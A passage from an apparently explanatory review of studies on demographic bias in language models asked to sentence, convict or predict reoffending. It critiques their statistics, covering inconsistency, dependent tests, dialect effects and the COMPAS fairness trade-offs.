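The headline result is harder to interpret because models told to play the judge may treat labels describing the judge as part of the role. Describing the presiding judge as homosexual shortened the sentence in seven of the nine models where it had a significant effect. The models may be imitating a stereotype of a lenient gay judge. A later version of the test could apply the label to a judge who retired last week instead of the presiding judge, which would help separate a reaction to the label from an attempt to play the character.

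Hu and colleagues also report slightly less bias on substance labels (about 39%) than on procedure labels (about 40%) across all 15 models, but the difference is too small to mean anything.

The season and the time of day offer a rough check on whether, with over a thousand cases, almost any change of wording would produce a significant shift. A crime at 3 p.m. should seem no worse than one at 9 a.m. Across 13 models, these two labels were significant in 6 of 26 tests, and about 5 would be expected by chance. The regression therefore doesn't flag every inserted sentence, which makes the far higher rates for wealth, court level and the judge's characteristics more convincing.

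### Noise can hide a bias

Erratic answers can also lower a model's count of biased labels. Suppose two models both shorten women's sentences by 2% on average, and a researcher tests each on 1,000 cases. In the steady model, the change in the logarithm of the sentence between the two versions of a case has a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 gives a standard error of 0.006. The bias is more than three times that, so the test detects it. In the erratic model, the standard deviation is 0.5, which raises the standard error to 0.016. The same bias is now only 1.3 standard errors, so the researcher records no bias.

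DeepSeek R1 32B changed its answer in 55% of cases, and the smallest of its published coefficients to reach significance was 0.028. For GLM 4, which gave much more consistent answers, an effect of 0.010 was significant. The test could find much smaller biases in GLM 4, so R1's total of 22 biased labels isn't comparable with GLM 4's 27.

Raising the temperature has a similar effect. For the 12 models that Hu and colleagues ran at both settings, the average number of biased labels fell from about 26 at a temperature of 0 to about 15 at a temperature of 1. The number fell in 11 of them, with the largest drop in Phi 4, from 39 to 12. These results don't show that a court can make a model fairer by making its answers more random.

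Part of the drop could be real, though, because a tiny preference that decides the outcome at a temperature of 0 only shifts the odds at a temperature of 1. Counting significant labels can't show whether the bias is smaller or just harder to detect. Averaging many runs of each version would remove most of the noise, so the researchers could compare the size of the bias at the two temperatures.

At a temperature of 0, LFM 40B was the only model in which the binomial test found no significant bias, but it also had the highest inconsistency of any model in the study, at 59%. At a temperature of 1, the test did find significant bias in LFM 40B (p = 0.003), so the first result was probably a failure to detect the model's biases. A court that chose the model with the fewest biased labels would have bought LFM 40B despite its inconsistency.

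Hu and colleagues also infer that noise hides bias from a comparison across models, but that evidence is much weaker. They report that models with higher inconsistency have fewer biased labels (p = 0.013). In their table the correlation is −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Much of that correlation comes from LFM 40B, which has an extreme score on both measures. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.34 and is no longer significant (p = 0.24). Leaving out DeepSeek R1 as well, the only other model above 22% inconsistency, weakens it to −0.24. The temperature results are better evidence because they compare each model with itself.

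### Related tests and unequal effects

The 96 results violate the binomial test's assumption of independence because all comparisons within a label share a reference version, and all labels use the same pool of judgments. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave longer sentences when the defence lawyer was Muslim, Buddhist or Christian than when the lawyer was an atheist. These count as three significant results, but a single odd response to the word "atheist" could have produced all of them.

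When results tend to occur together, luck produces unusually high and low counts more often than the formula implies, so the reported probabilities are too small. If the tests were independent, the number of labels flagged by luck would have a standard deviation of about 2.8. If dependence doubled that, a model with 25 biased labels would still be almost three standard deviations above the expected 9, and ten of the 15 models have at least that many. Mistral Small 3, with 19, would become doubtful.

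Researchers could run a better test on the answers the models have already given. They could randomly shuffle the version labels within each judgment, so that "male" and "female" no longer meant anything, and rerun all the regressions. Repeating this a thousand times would show how many significant results arise by chance when comparisons share a reference. To decide which individual biases to believe, they could use a standard correction such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts.

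Hu and colleagues ran four other checks. They tried two different ways of calculating the standard errors, included life and death sentences, and dropped cases filed before 2014, when Chinese courts published fewer of their judgments. The counts changed little, with Phi 4 never falling below 36 biased labels and LFM 40B never rising above 13. This is reassuring about the regressions, but every check still relies on counting significant labels, so none of them accounts for noise or dependence.

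Counting biased labels also gives small and large biases equal weight. GLM 4 gives defendants from another province sentences that are 1% longer, which is about 18 days on a 60-month sentence. LFM 7B takes more than 24 months off a 60-month sentence when the judge has no savings. Each of these effects adds one biased label to the model's total. By this count, Phi 4 is the most biased model in the study, with 39 labels against 26 for LFM 7B, but none of Phi 4's coefficients changes a 60-month sentence by more than about 6 months.

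## Evidence on race, sex, dialect and other characteristics

JudiFair uses only Chinese judgments and states each characteristic in a blunt sentence such as "Defendant is female." Other researchers have changed a party's race, sex, birthplace or dialect in cases from Poland, the United States and India, usually with fewer cases but sometimes with more natural cues. In these studies, some models gave harsher punishments to minority defendants, some to white defendants, and many showed no difference.

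### Sex, birthplace and education in a Polish theft

Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, a paper for the computational science conference ICCS, wrote a Polish indictment for smartphone theft and varied the name and sex of the accused. They gave three models 50 to 100 versions per experiment and asked for the verdict. In a follow-up, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (2025), they sent 600 versions of a similar theft indictment to each of two models at a temperature of 0. The table gives the average prison sentences in months.

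| Model | Women | Men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 70B (follow-up) | 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (follow-up) | 6.8 | 7.5 | 0.31 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, so neither paper found a sex bias in prison terms. Men got the longer sentence in all five results, but five independent results would all point the same way by chance one time in 16, and two of these five came from the same model, Mixtral. The first experiment could also have missed a real bias, because Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months for the same theft. Without a baseline from repeating identical prompts, we can't tell how much of that range came from the names rather than chance.

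The abstract of *Bias or Justice?* nevertheless reports significant gender bias. The only support for this in the gender experiment is that Llama gave men longer suspended sentences than women, 23.4 months against 20.9.

Birthplace mattered more, and in a direction that few people would have guessed. Gemma gave women born in Middle Eastern or African cities 2.4 months on average, and women born in Warsaw 4.5. Struniawski and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce inequalities in real sentencing, but the research they cite on ethnicity found harsher treatment of minorities, the opposite of what Gemma did. Llama gave foreign-born defendants shorter suspended sentences, which isn't necessarily lenient. The follow-up counted a prison term with no suspension as a suspension of zero months, and if the first paper did the same, a lower average could mean that more people went straight to prison.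 (Mixtral's birthplace figures are almost a copy of Llama's and clash with its own figures in the table above, so they look like a mistake.)

Mixtral also gave law graduates 5.3 months and people with a secondary technical education 8.0 months (p = 0.011). This difference may not be due to education, because the job and the wage changed along with it. The p-value is also not strong evidence, because there were six possible pairs of education levels to compare.

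In the follow-up, Llama's average sentence rose from 5.3 months for defendants without children to 5.9 months for those with five, a small but statistically significant increase. The paper reports the same averages, correlation and p-values for the value of the stolen item, so at least one set must be wrong. Its abstract also claims disparities in how the models treat mothers, but the results include no test of this.

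Struniawski and colleagues discarded 35 of Llama's answers and 40 of Mixtral's as unusable. One of these was a fragment of code that set the sentence at 6 months for a woman and 8 months for anyone else. A single answer is weak evidence, but discarding such answers may remove some of the bias the researchers wanted to measure.

### Simulated jurors and the defendant's race

An American mock trial showed a clearer effect of race, which disadvantaged white defendants. Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Jurors*, gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial in 24 versions. The defendant was Black or white, a landscaper or a dentist, and faced one or five allegations, which came to light after 5, 20 or 35 years. Each model answered each version 32 times, giving 2,304 answers in total, so the comparison allows for variation between repeated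 answers.

The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants (95% interval 1.29 to 1.93). Sun and colleagues write that white defendants were 1.58 times more likely to be found guilty, which slightly overstates the difference because 1.58 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The models convicted in 21% of answers overall, so this ratio corresponds to convicting roughly 17% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants. Dentists were also convicted slightly more often than landscapers.

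Claude showed no significant race effect, but its answers varied so little that they left little room for one to appear. Its guilt ratings clustered tightly around 62 out of 100, and it almost never convicted.

Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions, including how worried they were about appearing racist. That question could easily have made them more lenient towards the Black defendant. However, a pilot without the nine questions found the same lean against white defendants, so the questions can't be the whole explanation. A bigger limitation is that all 2,304 answers concern one trial. The models rated the white defendant as a slightly more typical sex offender, and in a robbery or drugs case the stereotype might well work against the Black defendant instead.

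*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) reports 432,000 decisions from 20 models playing jurors of different ideologies in controversial American criminal cases. The juror's ideology strongly affected how severe the verdict was, and an emotional statement by the defendant could backfire. A race effect found with one kind of simulated juror may therefore not appear with another.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found hardly any effect of race in more recent models. The study tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on short scenarios from ten fields, including criminal sentencing. Changing names, for example from "James Smith" to "Jamal Washington", or the stated race reversed 2.2% of decisions on average and close to none in criminal justice. Changing the prestige of a source, for example from a Harvard study to a community college one,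 reversed 5.8%.

Basu and Chakraborty estimated the noise at about 5% from pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. A new name is unlikely to change fewer decisions than a new comma, so that baseline is probably too high for these scenarios. The sentencing test also used only ten scenarios per model. Even if none of the roughly 110 pairs from all the models had produced a reversal, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. When Basu and Chakraborty built scenarios from the charges, records and ages of real American defendants, GPT-5.2 reversed its decisions more often than the models had on the invented scenarios.

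### Appearance, sexual orientation, caste and religion

Dai and Lin's benchmark of 7,700 Chinese case texts covers characteristics that most other tests leave out, such as looks. Dai and Lin tested six models but compared only the charges the models chose, because most of them were too poor at predicting prison terms. For nearly every characteristic, accuracy on the altered cases was within 4 percentage points of that on the originals. The exception was Lawyer-LLaMA, a model for legal work, whose accuracy fell by 57 points when the text described the defendant as pretty.

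The same answers scored 0.96 on a leniency scale that runs from −1 to 1. The scale counts an answer with no valid charge as lenient, so the model may have stopped answering properly rather than favoured attractive defendants. Most of the other models had slightly negative scores, which Dai and Lin interpret as harshness towards defendants in the altered cases. That is hard to check because they give no score for the unaltered cases, and a model that picks severe charges for everyone would score below zero without any bias.

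Llama2-Chinese, another of the six models, was inconsistent but showed little bias. Its answers on altered cases agreed with its original answers only slightly more than they would by chance, but its accuracy never changed by more than 4 points.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* collected 3,236 usable sentencing recommendations from six models. On average, the models recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, mainly in scenarios where sexual orientation was relevant to the story. None of the explanations mentioned orientation, so a judge reading them could not have told that it made a difference.

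Indian research adds caste and region. *InSaAF* (2024) gives a model a situation and a section of the Indian Penal Code, and asks whether the section applies. One prompt is about murder and "Prabodh, a Marathi male". The researchers then change only the identity. The prompt contains both a name and a label, so either could cause a change in the answer. A yes-or-no question about whether murder law applies would also not reveal any effect on sentence length.

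Bail has had less attention. *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of favourable predictions based on Hindi bail documents differed by 23.7 percentage points between Hindus and Muslims. But the predictions came from a decision tree, which is much simpler than a language model, and the study compared different real cases, which may have differed in more than religion.

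### African American English in criminal judgments

The best-known result in this field concerns dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues had models convict or acquit someone in an unspecified criminal trial. The only evidence was a text in African American English or in standard American English. Overall, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English, according to UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds*. The preprint gives the rates for each model.

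| Model | African American English | Standard American English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 36.8% | 30.5% | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 83.1% | 78.6% | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 93.7% | 89.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 55.8% | 56.0% | −0.2 |
| RoBERTa base | 82.1% | 77.7% | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 63.3% | 44.2% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 14.5 |

Seven of these eight models were harsher on speakers of African American English, and the gaps for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large. The models also chose between life and death for a first-degree murderer, and most of them again leaned against the dialect. (They tended to choose death more often for women than for men, whichever dialect the text was in.)

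The experiment differs greatly from a real trial. A court whose only evidence was a text unrelated to the crime would have to acquit everybody, so even GPT-4's 35% conviction rate for standard English is unjustified. The experiment measures a model's bias when it has no relevant evidence, and that bias could be much weaker if the file contained security footage and a guilty plea.

Training may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites work finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in the dialect.

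Hofmann and colleagues' design can't separate a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's low prestige. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both suggest a Black speaker, but only Pidgin is stigmatized. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning, which ten models judged in housing scenarios such as choosing a tenant. The distinction would matter in court too, because prejudice against low-prestige speech could harm a white defendant with a rural dialect.

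### Naming a race and hinting at it

Models may have learned caution about race labels but not about indirect cues, which would explain some of the conflicting results. There is decent evidence for this. Models gave fairly positive descriptions of African Americans when Hofmann and colleagues named the group, but negative ones when they used only African American dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* notes that the contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were trained with human feedback. However, the contrast was in adjectives about character, so it doesn't establish that GPT-4 would have acquitted more defendants if the prompt had called them Black.

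*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) gives an example of the caution in immigration decisions, the closest these experiments come to asylum. In an interview, GPT-3.5 answered that choosing an applicant solely because of gender would be discrimination. Gender and country of origin also had little influence when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between applicants, although the models somewhat favoured more privileged groups.

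Models can also be too cautious about race. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared emergency call transcripts that described the suspect as a Black man with transcripts that gave no race. In the most racially loaded scenario, 7 of 11 models assigned lower urgency in English when the transcript included this description, and only one model assigned higher urgency in either English or Mandarin. In another scenario, the description led five models to assign higher urgency in English and none to assign lower urgency.

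The jurors' harshness towards white defendants might also be an overcorrection. Of the nine questions they answered, the one about appearing racist drew the answers that varied most with the defendant's race. But Sun and colleagues found no sign in their main analysis that this worry explained the guilt ratings, and a model's answer about its worries may have little to do with how it rated guilt.

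Stating a characteristic doesn't guarantee fair treatment. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a large model wrongly predicted reoffending 1.5 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, and 2.21 times as often when the prompt included race. That model predates most of the training that might have made it more cautious. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the theory that training makes models cautious when a characteristic is stated. Telling models that a tweet was in African American English made their ratings of its writer more biased, in every model and for every trait. Training may cover the names of races better than the names of dialects, but this is a guess.

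The same paper found more bias when a model compared two tweets directly than when it rated them separately. In the jury experiment, the format seemed to reverse the effect of the defendant's status. When o1 saw two transcripts together, it rated the high-status defendant as less likely to be guilty, but in separate trials the three models combined convicted high-status defendants more often. Judges normally decide one case at a time, so separate trials are the better guide.

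### Names with baggage and cases with one obvious answer

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) found that models including GPT-4 gave worse advice, for example about buying a car, for names associated with racial minorities and women, and the worst advice for names associated with Black women. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found that small models also respond to a name's popularity and the age it suggests. In its fill-in-the-blank test, both mattered more than race, and the order of the two names mattered most. A researcher who replaces a common white name with a rarer Black one may therefore be measuring the effect of the name's rarity.

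A few peculiar names can also produce an apparent group effect. Suppose a clerk tests 1,000 burglary files with five names for each group. The model treats nine of the names alike but adds 5 months for one group B name, perhaps because a notorious criminal shares it. The average gap between the groups is then 1 month, and with 1,000 files it may look highly significant. But the clerk tested only five group B names, for which the model added 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 months. The average is 1 month with a standard error of 1 month, so the test shows very little about how the model treats group B names in general. Using many more names would fix this.

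Some cases give bias little chance to appear. In the police dispatch test, mentioning a Black suspect made almost no difference when the call reported a stabbing or a street fight in progress, since nearly any dispatcher would treat those as urgent. In the Polish theft case, Llama 2's median sentence was 6 months however many children the defendant had, so it seems to have given a standard answer for this crime. Dai and Lin suggest that the facts of the crime largely settle the charge, which would hide effects that might appear in sentence lengths.

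Bias also depends on the task. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that models favoured African Americans, women and young people when making decisions, but showed very little bias when writing summaries. A court that uses a model only to summarise files may therefore see less bias, though the experiment did not involve court files.

### Which findings hold up

The table sets out the court experiments that used a stated characteristic or a name.

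| Experiment | Country and task | Models and cases | Cue | Result | Repeat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struniawski and colleagues, first paper | Poland, sentence for theft | 3 models, 50–100 versions of one case per experiment | Name and sex, birthplace | No significant sex gap in prison terms; one model gave foreign-born women 2.1 months less | No |
| Struniawski and colleagues, follow-up | Poland, sentence for theft | 2 models, 600 versions of one case | Name and sex | No significant sex gap | No |
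| Sun and colleagues | United States, verdict on sexual assault | 3 models, one trial in 24 versions | Race in the transcript | Odds of conviction 1.58 times as high for white defendants | 32 runs of each version |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Invented English-language cases, sentencing | 11 models, 10 cases each | Names and stated race | Almost no decisions reversed | Rough, about 5% |
| Dai and Lin | China, criminal charge | 6 models, 550 cases in 14 versions | Labels and descriptions | Mostly under 4 points of accuracy; one large outlier | No |

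These experiments provide no evidence that language models in general are harsher on women or on openly identified minorities. When a stated race or foreign birthplace clearly affected a verdict or prison term, it tended to favour the minority defendant. However, very different models showed a fairly consistent bias against African American English. The dialect experiments on convictions tested no model newer than GPT-4, and later dialect experiments covered judgements about character and housing instead of verdicts.

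Bias varies greatly between models. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) stated people's race directly in a set of moral dilemmas. DeepSeek V3.2 decided against Hispanic people 25.6% of the time and in their favour 9.7% of the time, while Gemma 2 9B showed no effect for any group. Yet Gemma 2 9B roughly halved the prison terms of foreign-born women in the Polish theft case, so even a perfect score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

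It is much harder to tell whether the country matters. Men got slightly longer sentences in the Polish experiments, while in JudiFair women got longer ones from most of the models that reacted to sex. The experiments differed in law, language, crimes and most of the models used, and any of these could explain the contrast. None of these experiments gave the same models the same court files with a label, then a name, then dialect, which would at least separate the effect of the cue from that of the case.

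## Unequal errors between groups

A biased model can still make errors of the same size for every group. In an example by Hu and colleagues, the court gave everyone 150 months and the model gave men 100 and women 200, an error of 50 months for both groups.

The invented blunt model, which gives every burglar 24 months, is the reverse case. Its average sentence for each group matches the court's, but its errors are much larger for group B. The group B burglar whose sentence rises from 12 months to 24 is not helped when another burglar's falls from 36 months to 24.

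### Errors in months and in per cent

Hu and colleagues summarise a model's errors in two ways. If *m* is the model's sentence for a case, *c* is the court's and *n* is the number of cases, then

mean absolute error = (|*m*₁ − *c*₁| + … + |*m*ₙ − *c*ₙ|) / *n*

mean absolute percentage error = 100% × (|*m*₁ − *c*₁|/*c*₁ + … + |*m*ₙ − *c*ₙ|/*c*ₙ) / *n*

The group with the larger error in months can have the smaller percentage error. Suppose a model is off by 12 months for robbers from group A, who got 120 months in court, and by 6 months for burglars from group B, who got 24. Group A's error is larger in months, but it is only 10% of the court's sentence, while group B's is 25%. The percentage error is also undefined when the court imposed no prison time, because the formula divides by zero.

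At a temperature of 0, the mean absolute error across 15 models was about 65 months, ranging from 46 months for DeepSeek R1 32B to 111 for LFM 40B. The mean percentage error was about 219%, and Hu and colleagues conclude from this that the models are generally several times harsher than the courts.

The average error of 219% implies a lot of over-prediction. A sentence can't be shorter than zero, so a prediction that is too low can be off by at most 100%. Even if half of the answers were too low by 100%, the other half would have to be too high by 338% on average.

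A few very large errors can raise this average a lot, so the typical sentence may not be several times too long. If the court gave a burglar 1 month and the model gives him 36, the error is 3,500%. If 5% of cases were like that, they would add 175 percentage points to the average. LFM 40B also pulls the average up, because its error was 555% while the other 14 models averaged 194%. A median would have been more informative.

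Some of the harshness may come from the prompt's sample answer of 180 months and its instruction to treat unmentioned mitigating factors as absent.

### Scoring two versions against one sentence

To test for imbalanced inaccuracy, Hu and colleagues reuse the fixed-effect regression from their bias test and replace the logarithm of the sentence with the size of the error in months:

|*m* − *c*| = *γ* + *α* × treated + *β*(case) + *ε*

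Here *α* is the number of months by which the error grows when the label changes, for example from "male" to "female". The same binomial test as before then checks whether a model has more significant results than chance would produce.

They report significant imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of the 15 models. The exception is DeepSeek R1, which had 9 labels with unequal errors, about as many as chance would produce. LFM 40B's place among the 14 is doubtful. Its overall p-value is 0.054 when they count individual effects significant at the 10% level and 0.108 when they count those significant at the 5% level, so its result is significant only if both the individual and overall tests use a 10% threshold. At a temperature of 1, the overall result was not significant even at the 10% level for 7 of 13 models, probably because noise hides unequal errors as it hides bias.

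These results say less about accuracy than they seem to, because Hu and colleagues compare both versions of a case with the same real sentence. Suppose the court gave the burglar 24 months, and the model gives the male version 36 and the female version 40. The errors are 12 and 16 months, so the error gap is 4 months. The bias is also 4 months. Whenever both of the model's sentences are too long,

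|*m*(female) − *c*| − |*m*(male) − *c*| = *m*(female) − *m*(male)

and the court's sentence drops out entirely. If both sentences are too short, the gap has the same size but the opposite sign, because a longer sentence is then closer to the court's. The two measures give different amounts only when one version is above the court's sentence and the other is below it.

Because the models predict sentences that are much too long, the tests for bias and unequal errors should mostly agree, and they do. For GLM 4, 22 label values have a significant effect in both tests, and the direction is the same for all 22. For Qwen2.5 7B, the direction is the same for all 19. Qwen2.5 7B gives the ethnic minority version of a case a sentence about 10% shorter than the Han version, and its error for the minority version is 10.3 months smaller. The model is too harsh on everyone but slightly less so on minority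 defendants, so its smaller error is not good evidence that it understands them better.

Hu and colleagues also find that models with more biased labels have more labels with unequal errors (p = 0.018). That is what one would expect from two tests that largely measure the same thing. (Mistral Small 3 offers no evidence either way, because its published error results are a copy of its bias coefficients.)

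DeepSeek R1 had 22 biased labels but only 9 with unequal errors, possibly because its over-prediction is less extreme. Its percentage error was the lowest of the 15 models, at 122%. If its sentences are more often a mix of longer and shorter than the court's, the same shift would increase some errors and reduce others. Noise could explain the result equally well, since the model changed its answer in more than half of the cases.

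This test also can't detect the blunt model's unequal errors, because that model gives both versions of a file the same answer. Hu and colleagues could look for such errors without running any model again. Because the judgments usually record the defendant's actual gender, the researchers could keep only the version of each case that matches it and compare the errors for men and women. They would have to compare these errors within each type of crime, because if many of the women had committed fraud, for which sentences vary widely, the errors for women would be larger even if gender made no difference.

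### Accuracy for different groups of real litigants

In an earlier study, *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) compared errors across different real cases. They define a fair model as one that performs about equally well for every group. They trained fairly small language models on decisions from the European Court of Human Rights and the highest courts of the United States and Switzerland, and on Chinese criminal cases. For the European court, they compared accuracy by the applicant's age and gender and by whether the accused state was in Central or Eastern Europe. For the Chinese cases, where the model predicted which of six bands the prison term fell into, they compared accuracy by gender and region.

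Many of these comparisons showed clear differences in accuracy between groups. A likely cause is that ordinary training reduces the average error over all cases, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. The Swiss data contain about 50,000 decisions in German, 31,000 in French and only 4,000 in Italian. If a model were right about 80% of the German and French cases and 60% of the Italian ones, its overall accuracy would still be 79%. The model would be much less accurate for a court in Italian-speaking Ticino than that figure suggests.

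A gap of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats anyone unfairly, because the Italian cases might be harder. A court would need a comparison of real cases to find the gap and counterfactual prompts to rule out this explanation, since neither method can do both.

### The dispute over COMPAS

When the answer is yes or no, errors have no size, and researchers count how often each kind occurs. COMPAS, the American risk score, in effect answers yes or no to whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. Four quantities describe how well it does for a group:

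- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the score labels high risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the score labels low risk.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of those labelled high risk who do reoffend.

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk by COMPAS. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, because Black and white defendants labelled high risk reoffended at about the same rate. Statisticians call this predictive parity.

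Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these two findings are compatible and closely connected, because a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ between groups. She used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

(Predictive parity holds only roughly for COMPAS. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested 2,174 defendants with a score of 5 or more and found a statistically significant difference between the two groups in how many reoffended.)

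### Why equal reliability forces unequal error rates

The proof starts with a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* reoffend. The score correctly labels a share 1 − FNR of these reoffenders high risk, which gives *p*(1 − FNR)*N* true positives. The other (1 − *p*)*N* people don't reoffend, but the score wrongly labels a share FPR of them high risk, which gives (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N* false positives.

The PPV is the share of true positives among everyone labelled high risk. The ratio of false positives to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV:

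(1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. The false positive rates can then differ only because of *p*/(1 − *p*), so they must differ if the base rates do. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and the base rates are 50% and 30%. The table shows the results for 1,000 people in each group.

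| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 233 | 140 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are right | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A law-abiding person in group A is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as one in group B, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. This gap can arise without anyone deliberately building it into the formula. With the Broward base rates and the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rates would be 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants, which raised their false positive rate further.

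Chouldechova calculates how such a gap affects sentence lengths. Suppose a court gives 24 months to everyone labelled high risk and 12 months to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Here, that is 12 × (0.467 − 0.2), so group A's average sentence is 3.2 months longer.

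Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a label, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and so on for every other score. The average score in a group then equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Then each group must satisfy

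(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

which gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). This can hold for two different values of *p* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the score would have to predict perfectly.

### How much room the impossibility results leave

A court can make the error rates equal if it is willing to give up using the same threshold for both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for a high-risk label to 0.30 in the second group raises that group's false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as in the first group, and its false negative rate is then 26.6%.

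Chouldechova's identity implies that only about 54% of the high-risk labels in the second group would then be right, compared with about 73% in the first group if its false negative rate is also 26.6%. Two people with the same estimated risk could get different labels because they belong to different groups, and the court would be making the kind of distinction that a counterfactual prompt is designed to detect. The defendant with the high-risk label would have a strong complaint.

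The theorems rule out exact equality, but a court might accept approximate equality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports experiments on 18 real datasets that allowed small differences between groups and found many models that were approximately fair by several measures at once. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) also finds that approximate fairness is possible, but shows that as the groups' base rates move further apart, a model must give up more fairness to keep the same predictive power. It also proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair.

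The base rates may not be fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold when people adjust their behaviour to how a system classifies them. This result comes from a mathematical model of incentives, so it would be risky for a court to rely on it.

People can agree on the mathematics and still disagree about how a particular score behaves. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that COMPAS is calibrated for gender, meaning that women with a given score reoffend as often as men with that score, but it also quotes a finding that COMPAS puts too many women in its high-risk groups. It is hard to see how both can be true, so at least one probably holds only roughly.

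### Language models and the Broward defendants

In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants, including their age, gender, charge and criminal record. They asked the models for a yes or no answer on whether each person would commit another crime within two years. They compared the answers with the COMPAS scores and with the majority votes of laypeople who had read the same descriptions in an earlier study.

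According to arrest records, 47.6% of the defendants reoffended. The laypeople and COMPAS predicted reoffending at close to the true rate, but all three language models predicted it too often. The excess was largest for Hispanic defendants, followed by white and then Black defendants. Black defendants still got the most "yes" answers, almost 50% more than the other two groups, because their actual rate of reoffending was higher.

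The share of "yes" answers minus the base rate equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. The models therefore made more false positives than false negatives, and this imbalance was largest for Hispanic defendants. On average, the models' accuracy was within 2 percentage points of COMPAS's. A court that compared only accuracy would have considered the tools nearly interchangeable, even though the language models would have wrongly put many more people in the high-risk group.

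Mentioning the defendant's race had no consistent effect on errors. For Hispanic defendants, it made GPT-4o and Llama more accurate but Mistral NeMo less accurate. For Black defendants, it made Llama more accurate but not GPT-4o. Deleting race from the file would therefore reduce a group's errors with one model and increase them with another.

These models were from 2024 and received a few lines of text about each person. A newer model with a full case file may well do better. The constraint would remain, because Chouldechova's identity holds for any method of sorting people into two classes, including a human judge's decisions.

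### When the reference is wrong

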